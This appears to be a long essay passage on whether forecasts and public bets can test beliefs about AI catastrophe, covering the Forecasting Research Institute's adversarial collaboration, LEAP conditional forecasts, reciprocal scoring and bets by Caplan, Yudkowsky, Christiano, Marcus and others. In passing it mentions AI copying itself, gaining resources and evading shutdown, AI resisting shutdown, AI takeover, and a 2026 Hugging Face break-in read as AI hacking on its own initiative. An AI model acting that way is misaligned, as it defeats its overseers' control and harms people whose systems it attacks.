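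Speakers who avoid scoring also lose little, since few listeners ask why someone with strong views about AI has no forecasting record. With the panelists' permission, the institute could compare their private LEAP forecasts with what they tell journalists, which could help show whether concern for their reputation makes experts vaguer in public.

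## Whether short-term and conditional forecasts can test beliefs about catastrophe

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction by 2100 in time to learn from it. Forecasters' short-run records can't replace that score, because accuracy in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with views on extinction. The institute has tried several ways to get around this problem. The most direct is to ask people who disagree which nearer events would change their minds.

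### Events that should change people's minds

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together eleven sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and eleven AI safety researchers and other specialists who were concerned about catastrophe. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree in advance on what evidence would change each of their minds.

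They disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. At the start, the median sceptic gave it a 0.1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%.

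Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they stayed so far apart. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them gave the growing political attention to AI as the reason, so the arguments didn't cause all of the movement. Opponents in other fields don't often convert each other either. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had tried adversarial collaboration reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

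The participants and organisers suggested about 250 revealing events, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four that they spent about an hour on. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then worked out how likely those answers implied a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

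They ranked the questions by how much the answer would change people's estimates of catastrophe, weighted by the chance of getting that answer. Without the weighting, the most alarming events would always come first. For example, the sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe would rise to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size, the second with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage. But the sceptics gave this only a 0.25% chance, so they didn't expect to learn much from the question.

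| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Catastrophe if it happens (concerned) | Catastrophe if it happens (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
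| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

All the figures are medians for a group, so different people may lie behind two numbers in the same row.

### One update, step by step

The first question in the table narrowed the disagreement between the two sides the most. It resolves as yes if METR, or an evaluator with similar aims, concludes that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the pair at the middle of their ranking, a sceptic (alias Blake) and a concerned participant (alias Yael). Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%.

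Yael put the probability of catastrophe at 22.9% and gave evaluators a 31.5% chance of making the finding. Yael's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 30.5% if they made it and fall to 19.4% if they didn't. These answers imply that evaluators would make the finding in 42% of the futures that end in catastrophe (0.315 × 0.305 ÷ 0.229) and in 28% of those that don't, a ratio of about 1.48. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of catastrophe after the finding equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Yael's starting odds were 22.9 to 77.1, or 0.297, and 0.297 × 1.48 gives odds of 0.44, or a probability of 30.5%.

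For Blake the ratio is only 1.1, so the finding would raise Blake's estimate from 0.2% to 0.22%. To raise it to 22.9%, where Yael started, evaluators would have to find something about 150 times as likely in a future that ends in catastrophe as in one that doesn't. It is hard to think of anything that could happen by 2030 and meet that standard, except the early stages of the catastrophe itself.

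If evaluators made the finding, the gap between Yael and Blake would grow from 22.7 points to about 30, because Yael would move much further than Blake. If they didn't, it would shrink to about 19. The institute combined the pair's forecasts of the finding into a single probability of 22% and calculated an expected gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5%. That percentage comes from a measure based on logarithms. A plain average of the two gaps with the same weights gives about 21.7 points, so the best question in the project would close the gap by roughly one point on average.

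Even that point depends on whose probabilities we use as weights. If we use Yael's, the two possible revisions average 22.9%, where Yael began, and the expected gap doesn't shrink. This is true of anyone with consistent beliefs, since a person who expects to become less worried on average should already be less worried. If we use Blake's 15% chance of the finding, the expected gap falls to about 20.9 points. The expected convergence therefore comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely the finding is, which makes the question more like a bet between them than a neutral experiment.

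A sceptic with a low estimate of the risk should also think it unlikely that the answer to any question will raise that estimate greatly. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise it above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk is already an overall risk of 0.1%.

### A question that came due early

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, but one event on the list appears to have happened. To qualify, AI had to be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is on both lists. Yates (2026) reported in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof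 of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which he had discovered "working with Claude". The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

The written rules require a panel of researchers from Open Philanthropy to decide whether someone identified the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI system. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search himself but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A strict judge could say one suggestion isn't enough, but OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September gives the panel a second reason to answer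 yes.

If it does, the sceptics' median forecast of 20% will get a better Brier score (0.64) than the concerned group's 10% (0.81). The sceptics expected more of AI than the concerned group did, at least in mathematics.

Williams asks in a subtitle whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Both groups' forecasts from 2023 imply that such a result would be a poor warning. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved one of the problems and about 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.1%. On these figures, even such an impressive result should barely affect the disagreement, and it should make the concerned group slightly less worried.

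The break-ins of 2026 come closer to what the sceptics said would change their views, but they don't clearly meet the conditions of any of the questions. One question is whether a developer tries to disable or destroy an expensive model after the model seeks power, which can include hacking on its own initiative. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description of power-seeking, but stopping a single test run or adding a safeguard arguably wouldn't count as disabling the model.

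### Do people update as they said they would?

Participants' predictions of how their own beliefs would change were not very stable. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on the question about two growing disasters, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if those disasters happened was 37%. When they spent an hour, the median was 17%, below where most of them had started, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some may have reasoned that disasters of that size would frighten governments into acting. The organisers also discarded 13 answers, about 2% of the total, because they were logically inconsistent.

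Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered those estimates during the project because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously. The experts Philip Tetlock studied made the opposite error and changed their beliefs less than they had said they would. Choosing questions in advance is still useful because it creates a record of how much people say they would change their minds, but someone has to ask the same 22 people in 2030 what they believe then.

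Near-term questions may have done badly partly because the two groups disagreed more about dates than about outcomes. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people in most economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, such as extinction or a halving of the population, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. A lack of dramatic change by 2030 would therefore be some evidence against the concerned group's date but almost none against the sceptics' date.

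The definition of catastrophe also makes these beliefs harder to test. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Someone who expects AI to take control and keep several million people alive could be very worried and still give a low probability of catastrophe. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after moving some of the probability from catastrophe to a takeover that people survive.

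### Forecasts that assume slow or rapid progress

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another happens. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute's monthly panel, LEAP, forecast the probability of a catastrophe under slow and rapid scenarios for AI progress. The catastrophe had to be directly caused by AI and kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

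| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' forecasts don't imply that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths, because whatever makes progress rapid may also make it dangerous for other reasons. Suppose that catastrophe has an 11% chance if companies compete recklessly and a 1% chance if they don't, whatever the speed of progress, and that companies compete recklessly in nine in ten rapid futures but only one in ten slow ones. The risk is then 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1%, or 10%, if progress is rapid, and 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1%, or 2%, if it is slow. These invented figures reproduce the experts' forecasts exactly, although speed has no effect on the risk. In this example, a law that slowed research but left the companies just as reckless would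 not reduce the risk.

Forecasts from the same wave show that the panel wasn't estimating a purely causal effect. The median expert expected people to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress by 2030 was slow, and $31 billion if it was rapid. Progress after 2026 can't cause fraud in 2026, though faster progress during 2026 could explain some of the difference. The experts may also have treated rapid progress by 2030 as a sign that AI was already more capable than it seemed.

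In the adversarial collaboration, most participants also appeared to read conditions this way. One thought that if the economy grew by 15% in a year and humanity survived, the risk of catastrophe would be lower, not because growth makes people safer but because a very capable AI would then probably exist and would not have killed everyone. A new regulation can be similarly misleading, because it may reduce the danger while its passage shows that the danger has become obvious.

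LEAP's panelists did offer a causal explanation in their written reasons. They said that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, which is plausible and probably accounts for some of the difference between 2% and 10%. To isolate this effect, the institute could ask about an intervention, such as an international agreement that delays the same systems by five years while everything else stays as similar as possible. The answer would be more useful to a government, though it would be no easier to check.

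### The branch that never happens

If progress turns out to be rapid, nobody can score the forecasts that assumed it would be slow, so a panelist could have given 0.1% or 9% for that branch without affecting their score. Because only one branch will happen, no one will observe the difference between them, which is what matters most to policy. Markets that trade on conditional questions have the same problem. Even the panelists' forecasts for rapid progress could not be scored until 2100, and reaching that year without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against an estimate of 10%.

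Reality may also fit neither scenario well. When the panel first used these scenarios, the slow one described AI in 2030 as rarely producing feasible new solutions to difficult problems, and by 2026 AI had already done better than that in mathematics. But the rapid scenario also requires AI to master physical work. If AI in 2030 is superhuman at mathematics but clumsy at housework, panelists will have to decide which scenario is closer, and they may have assumed something different from both when they forecast catastrophe.

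People can also imagine different events when they read the same condition. If the condition is that an AI resists shutdown, someone who fears AI may picture a system that defies a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a laboratory demonstration that only technically qualifies. They would then give different estimates even if they would react the same way to any particular event.

### When the condition has already come true

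For a study published in 2025, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most of the experts didn't expect a model to do that before 2030. Working with SecureBio, the non-profit behind the test, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, seemed to have done it already.

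Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk had already risen fivefold. One objection is that the test consists of written questions, and a model that answers them well may still be of limited help to a novice who has to grow and handle a virus. The early result may also show that the test was easier for AI than the experts had supposed, and if so, they would be right to raise their risk estimates by less than they had said. They had also imagined the capability arriving some years later, perhaps alongside other new tools for making pathogens.

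These objections are reasonable, but they show how someone can back out of a conditional forecast after the condition is met. The experts could have prevented this by saying beforehand what else they were assuming, or by naming a second test that would make them take the first more seriously. The institute could also have asked them the question again once they knew the result, and compared the new answers with 1.5%.

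A year without an epidemic is only weak evidence about which estimate is right. Such a year has a 99.7% chance on the lower estimate and a 98.5% chance on the higher, so it shifts the odds toward the lower by a factor of only 1.012. Shifting the odds tenfold would take about 190 such years.

### An order that didn't count

LEAP's ninth wave also included questions that could resolve sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought extinction from AI was much less likely than experts did. Since superforecasters now consider a smaller disaster at least as likely as experts do, one such event would be weak evidence about which group is right about extinction.

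Another question was when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median forecast was a 50% chance by 2030, among both experts and superforecasters. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

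The ruling followed the written criteria, but a forecaster could score well under it for the wrong reasons. Suppose one panelist gave a restriction only a 5% chance because she thought no government would dare to interfere with a leading American company. Her reasoning proved wrong within days, but that won't hurt her score. Another panelist might have given 5% because he thought, as some panelists argued, that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a company may release it. The June order supports his reasoning, yet the two will get the same score. If the institute had also asked about any government order limiting access to a model, their scores on that question would have differed.

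### Letting other people decide

Rules this narrow can miss the event that everyone had in mind. Forecasters can instead settle a question by what other forecasters or a panel say, which is also possible when the truth won't be known in time. They call this intersubjective resolution.

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Tetlock and others proposed in 2021, is one way to reward careful forecasts of extinction risk without waiting for the outcome. Organisers recruit two groups of skilled forecasters who can't confer. Members of each group predict the other group's median forecast, and the closer they get, the better they score. If they expect the other group to be careful and well informed, their best strategy is to work out the true probability, because the other group will be trying to do the same.

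The method's weakness is that it rewards agreement with the other group, which is the same as accuracy only if that group is right. Suppose an expert believes that the risk of extinction is 12% but knows that the other group consists of superforecasters, whose median will be about 0.4%. Her squared error from that median would be about 0.013 if she reported 12% and close to zero if she reported 0.4%, so she has an incentive to hide her belief. Two groups that share a mistake, or that both settle on a familiar published figure, can keep scoring well indefinitely.

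A panel's verdict also persuades only people who respect the panel. In the adversarial collaboration, the most informative question for each side before 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. If three of the five named safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%. That question was the most likely to push the two sides further apart.

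### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's first wave used a simpler form of the method. The institute wanted to know whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid, but recognised that people might still disagree about this when the time came. It therefore asked panelists what percentage of LEAP's members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The institute's report then said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

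Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that the two statements are different. If a pollster predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, that doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The blogger titotal then worked through the mathematics and helped persuade the institute that it had made an error.

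Two experts can expect the same share of the panel to choose "rapid" even if one thinks rapid progress is less than a quarter as likely as the other does. Suppose the first expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects the whole panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and nobody to choose it otherwise. Her expected share is 23%. The second gives rapid progress only a 5% chance, but expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. His expected share is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20%, which is also 23%.

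Both experts should report this average only because LEAP scored the question by squared error. If it had used absolute error, the best answers would have been 0% for the first expert and 20% for the second. Few people are likely to have worked this out at the end of a three-and-a-half-page question. One superforecaster said he had misread it, so the 23% probably mixes predictions of votes with ordinary probabilities, in unknown proportions.

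By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger, one of the report's authors, defended the design, arguing that even if a panelist will call progress rapid whatever happens, it is still useful to ask that person what everyone else will say. He also said that the error had no large effect on the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. titotal agreed that this was fair to the report as a whole, but replied that only a handful of its 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that the institute had featured the answer to this question in its announcement.

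The error also removes an obvious way to combine the two catastrophe forecasts from the ninth wave. Turning 2% and 10% into one overall estimate requires a probability for each scenario and a forecast for the moderate one. The 23% is not one of these missing numbers, although it looks like one.

Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one included household robots that could load a dishwasher, which forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect until 2032, so it may have led panelists to treat fast progress as normal. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Wording can have an enormous effect on estimates of small risks. Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage. The median was one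 in 15 million when they were asked for odds of one in some number and given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

titotal's remedy was to ask each expert directly how likely rapid progress is, and then to ask separately how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" as its most common answer. The institute could score the second answer in 2030. It would still have no way to score the first, but readers would at least know what each expert believed.

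## Bets on AI progress and AI catastrophe

Two people who disagree about AI can force each other to be precise by betting, without the help of a forecasting institute. They have to agree on an event, a deadline and a judge, and each could lose money through any gap in the wording. During the 2012 US election, when commentators were attacking Nate Silver's forecasts, the economist Alex Tabarrok argued that Silver should bet publicly on the outcome. He made the argument in *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (Tabarrok, 2012), whose title gave the idea its slogan. In *Bets and Beliefs*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he shares with Tyler Cowen, he added that the tax takes money from people who talk nonsense and also reduces the amount of nonsense by making people think more carefully.

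Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan, who teach economics at the same university, agree. In *The Silence of the Bets*, a post on his blog Bet On It, Caplan calls bets a very good way to find out what people think and who is right. He also promises never to shame an opponent who loses, because a loser has "far more honor" than people who live by "loose and idle talk". If listeners shared that attitude, they would penalise honest errors less and reward vague claims less. Both changes make precision more attractive in the payoff model above.

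Cowen fears that a duty to bet would tax ideas. Caplan answers in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* (Bet On It) that such a duty would tax people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when given constructive criticism.

Money may also be a poor measure of belief. A reader of Bet On It argued that in most public bets the money matters far less to the bettors than prestige, and that if the stakes were large enough to matter, differences in wealth would distort the bet. Elon Musk is an extreme case. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged his views on AI. In 2024 Musk predicted AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk took neither bet. He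 had a fortune of about $200 billion, so $10 million was to him like $5 to someone who has $100,000.

Bettors can also win because of how a bet is worded. In 2008 Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 but, as another reader of Bet On It pointed out, didn't officially leave until 30 days after Caplan had won. He won under the agreed terms, but his list of victories doesn't show how close he came to losing.

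### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky did, looked for something to bet on. They chose whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which most participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament also thought unlikely. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his probability that an AI built before the contest would win gold by 2025 as 8%, and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%.

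Yudkowsky and Christiano staked "epistemic credit" instead of money. Yudkowsky's probability for the event was twice Christiano's, so he would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit, if it happened. If it didn't, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits. By his own estimate, Yudkowsky's expected gain was only 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, so he would have needed about twenty such bets to expect a gain of one bit.

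Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding even a second bet. Yudkowsky suggested events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky would have won only once the end looked close, which left little time to pay him.

Christiano later wrote detailed settlement rules on the question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* at Manifold, a site where people bet play money. The AI would get 4.5 hours for each day's problems, and a company couldn't make a hundred separate attempts and report the best. The two men's earlier statements still left it unclear whether an attempt months after the contest would count. The timing didn't matter in the end, because systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42,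 exactly the gold threshold, in July 2025. Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes.

The loss is only weak evidence against Christiano's wider views. Both systems failed on problem 6, the hardest, and he had separately given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) therefore judged the outcome "not super clear cut". Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Christiano also noted that Yudkowsky had picked the prediction he most disagreed with. An opponent who can choose the question will look for your weakest forecast, so losing on that one doesn't show that the rest are equally weak.

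Christiano had nevertheless said in advance that a gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a sudden "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%. These are reputational bets of the kind Philip Tetlock asked his experts to make. They are more useful to an outsider than the bit of credit, because they connect a school mathematics contest to the questions people worry about.

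### Exams and pictures

Caplan's own bet on AI quickly went wrong. In January 2023 he reported that ChatGPT had scored 31 out of 100 on his labour economics midterm, a D. He thought at least 95% of new technologies greatly overpromise. Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI and later a co-founder of Mechanize, bet him $500 at even odds that an AI would earn an A on at least five of six midterms by January 2029. The terms in *AI Bet!* made Caplan the grader but let Barnett appeal to Tabarrok.

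About three months later, GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73, an A. Caplan writes in Bet On It's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he first suspected his blog post was in the model's training data, so he gave GPT-4 an exam from a new course. It got the top score, and in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* Caplan called it "the real deal". The bet remains open until 2029, but he changed his mind about the exams within months. When he made the bet, a reader had warned him about the 95% rule, which says that someone who always predicts failure will usually be right but will miss every technology that transforms the world.

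The blogger Scott Alexander, by contrast, claimed victory too early in a bet on image models. In June 2022 these models produced attractive pictures but got details of the instructions wrong, such as which object went on top of which. Alexander expected this to improve within months. A commenter called Vitor replied that truly solving it seemed "AI-complete", or as hard as building human-level AI, and offered to bet. They agreed on $100 and a deadline of June 2025. According to Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, a model had to get three of five prompts right, with ten tries at each. One prompt asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library carrying a raven that is holding a key.

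In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, but he withdrew the claim after readers objected that the pictures weren't accurate enough. The terms had fixed the prompts and the number of tries, but people could still disagree about whether the pictures were accurate enough. He announced a win again in mid-2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, when newer models had improved enough to meet the terms within the deadline.

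In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet on its specific terms but denies that AI has mastered how parts fit into wholes. Five prompts can't prove mastery, but they are better evidence against Vitor's claim, since he accepted them as a test and models passed without reaching human-level AI.

### What the odds say about belief

A bettor who risks *a* to win *b* expects to gain money only if the chance of winning is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). In several open bets, this fraction is the minimum confidence a bettor needs to back AI, unless they also bet for pleasure or publicity.

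| AI will ... | Stake on AI | Stake against | Confidence needed to back AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| earn As on five of six Caplan midterms by January 2029 | $500 | $500 | 50% |
| do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% |
| write a top-quality mathematics paper by March 2030 | 1 part | 3 parts | 25% |
| raise US output per person by 15% in a year by the end of 2033 | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% |

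The bet on ten tasks is between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that a panel would judge the bet and the loser would give to the winner's chosen charity. Brundage had to be more than 91% sure of winning to accept the odds, while Marcus could expect to gain if he thought AI was even 10% likely to fail, so the bet is strong evidence of Brundage's confidence but weak evidence of Marcus's.

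That bet has a year to run. The easier tasks include following the plot of a new film and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three others require Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage can miss two tasks, so he needs at least one of those three. The Riemann proof may not count as one of them, because Levent Alpöge guided the search. An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but it predates this year's results. Marcus also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

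In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gave Tamay Besiroglu, another founder of Mechanize, 3:1 odds against an AI writing a math paper as good as the best of that year. Under the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025), the paper must be in number theory, the AI must work without detailed human guidance and use at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt is the judge. His odds required 75% confidence that he would win, but by February 2026 he had written "I now expect to lose this bet", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

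Caplan also judges his own bet with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, by the end of 2044, Caplan finds it plausible that the world economy has grown explosively or that disaster has struck. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan first describes the disagreement in ordinary language, then dismisses that description as "vague poetry" and gives the exact terms. Letting an opponent decide works only between people who trust each other, but it means the bettors don't have to specify everything that could happen in two decades.

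### The growth bet of August 2026

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of the largest new bet, which took two days to negotiate on X. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen together staked $60,000 that US output per person would rise 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against it.

Most of the document closes loopholes. The bettors compare each quarter's figure with the highest one from at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession won't count. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the bettors will still divide by the number of humans. If a figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, they have to wait for the government's third estimate. Nobody has put money in escrow, so payment depends on the bettors' honour.

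Even these terms don't fully capture the idea of explosive growth. If output per person grew 14% a year for three years, it would rise by 48%. Most economists would call that explosive, but the sceptics would still win the bet. The 20% in the table may also understate how likely the other side thinks explosive growth is. Such growth would make Americans much richer on average, so extra dollars might matter less to the winners. If a dollar would be worth half as much to them, they would need to think the event at least 33% likely for the bet to be worth taking. This matters less for MacAskill, whose winnings would go to a charity in a field such as AI safety.

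### Borrowing against the end of the world

Someone who bets on extinction can't collect afterwards, so the optimist has to pay first. In January 2017 Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. If AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan reproduces the full terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Under those terms, the world hasn't ended if any biological humans are still "running around" on the Earth's surface, so Yudkowsky would lose even if AI had seized power and left a few people alive there.

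Suppose Yudkowsky discounts future money at 2% a year after inflation, leaving aside any chance of doom. He then values $100 in 2017 as much as about $129 in 2030. He pays $200 only if the world survives, so if the probability of doom is *p*, his expected payment is $200 × (1 − *p*). This is less than $129 only if *p* is above about 35%. At a discount rate of 5%, $100 in 2017 is worth about $189 in 2030, and the bet favours him if *p* is above about 6%. At 5.5%, it is worth about $200, and the bet favours him if *p* is above zero.

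An observer who doesn't know how Yudkowsky values future money can't tell whether he thought doom by 2030 was 6% or 60% likely. Caplan called the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Yudkowsky gave another motive in the terms, which required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to save the world.

In 2026 a second pessimist, Greg Colburn, took $250 from Caplan and will owe $500 on the same date and conditions. Interest matters much less in this bet because it lasts less than four years. Colburn can expect to gain only if he puts the chance of doom by 2030 above roughly 46% at 2% interest, or 40% at 5%, so his acceptance is better evidence of what he believes. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) remarks that nobody else had tried to make this bet with him since 2017, although Yudkowsky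 has "legions of disciples". But most people who worry about AI have good reason to refuse these terms. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% would be paying about 19% a year after inflation on a loan she will very probably have to repay.

Caplan also asks why pessimists aren't borrowing heavily from other lenders to enjoy their last years. A bank loan wouldn't have to be repaid if the world ended either, so a pessimist who can get a low interest rate should prefer the bank to Caplan, however sure she is of doom. But a moderate estimate of the risk only slightly raises the interest rate worth paying. A 10% chance that the world ends within four years adds about 2.7 percentage points a year. Ordinary borrowers already pay a larger premium than that on unsecured loans, and someone who thinks she has a 90% chance of surviving still has to plan for the repayments.

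Some people would rather bet on events that make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on data centres. Someone worried about AI catastrophe who won such a bet would expect to live to spend the money. But her willingness to bet would depend on whether she thought Congress would act, as well as on her view of AI.

### Cowen's challenge to short the market

Cowen prefers to look at people's investments, which he has called their real bets. For years he has asked people who fear an AI catastrophe why they aren't short the market, meaning invested to profit if share prices fall. In *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he complained that he kept hearing "first-order wrong" answers.

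Cowen renewed the challenge in August 2026. The journalist Tom Chivers had replied that betting against shares would be a terrible idea because he expected AI to boost the economy enormously. He also saw some chance that AI would kill everyone, which would make the bet pointless. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen suggested staying invested and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on "out of the money" put options. These give the holder a right to sell at a price well below today's, so they cost little and pay out only if the price falls severely. He argued that most of the bad scenarios include a period of visible trouble in which the holder could cash in.

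In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen added that someone who buys puts with savings and then dies suddenly has not had to consume less. This addresses sudden doom but not the likelier outcome that nothing terrible happens. Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance of an AI-driven crash in the next ten years that leaves her time to collect. If she buys $5,000 of puts a year, she spends up to $50,000. To break even on that belief alone, the puts would have to pay about $500,000, a hundred times the annual premium. She might still buy them as insurance, but choosing not to isn't a sign that she thinks the risk is zero.

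In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Matthew Yglesias (2026) reports that people worried about AI risk mostly gave him bullish investment advice. They told him to buy Nvidia shares, and some recommended options that pay if the whole market soars. They expect AI to transform the economy whether or not it later kills everyone, so for an investor the opposing view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias admits it is "a little embarrassing" that their position isn't easier to tell apart from optimism. Cowen doesn't count such purchases, because shares can earn a normal return even if the buyer's theory is wrong.

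In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he also argued that anyone who expects the market not to fall before extinction is predicting that their arguments will never persuade more investors. This doesn't follow, because investors can become more afraid of extinction and still pay more for AI companies if they expect larger profits in the meantime. Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading, despite its researchers' warnings.

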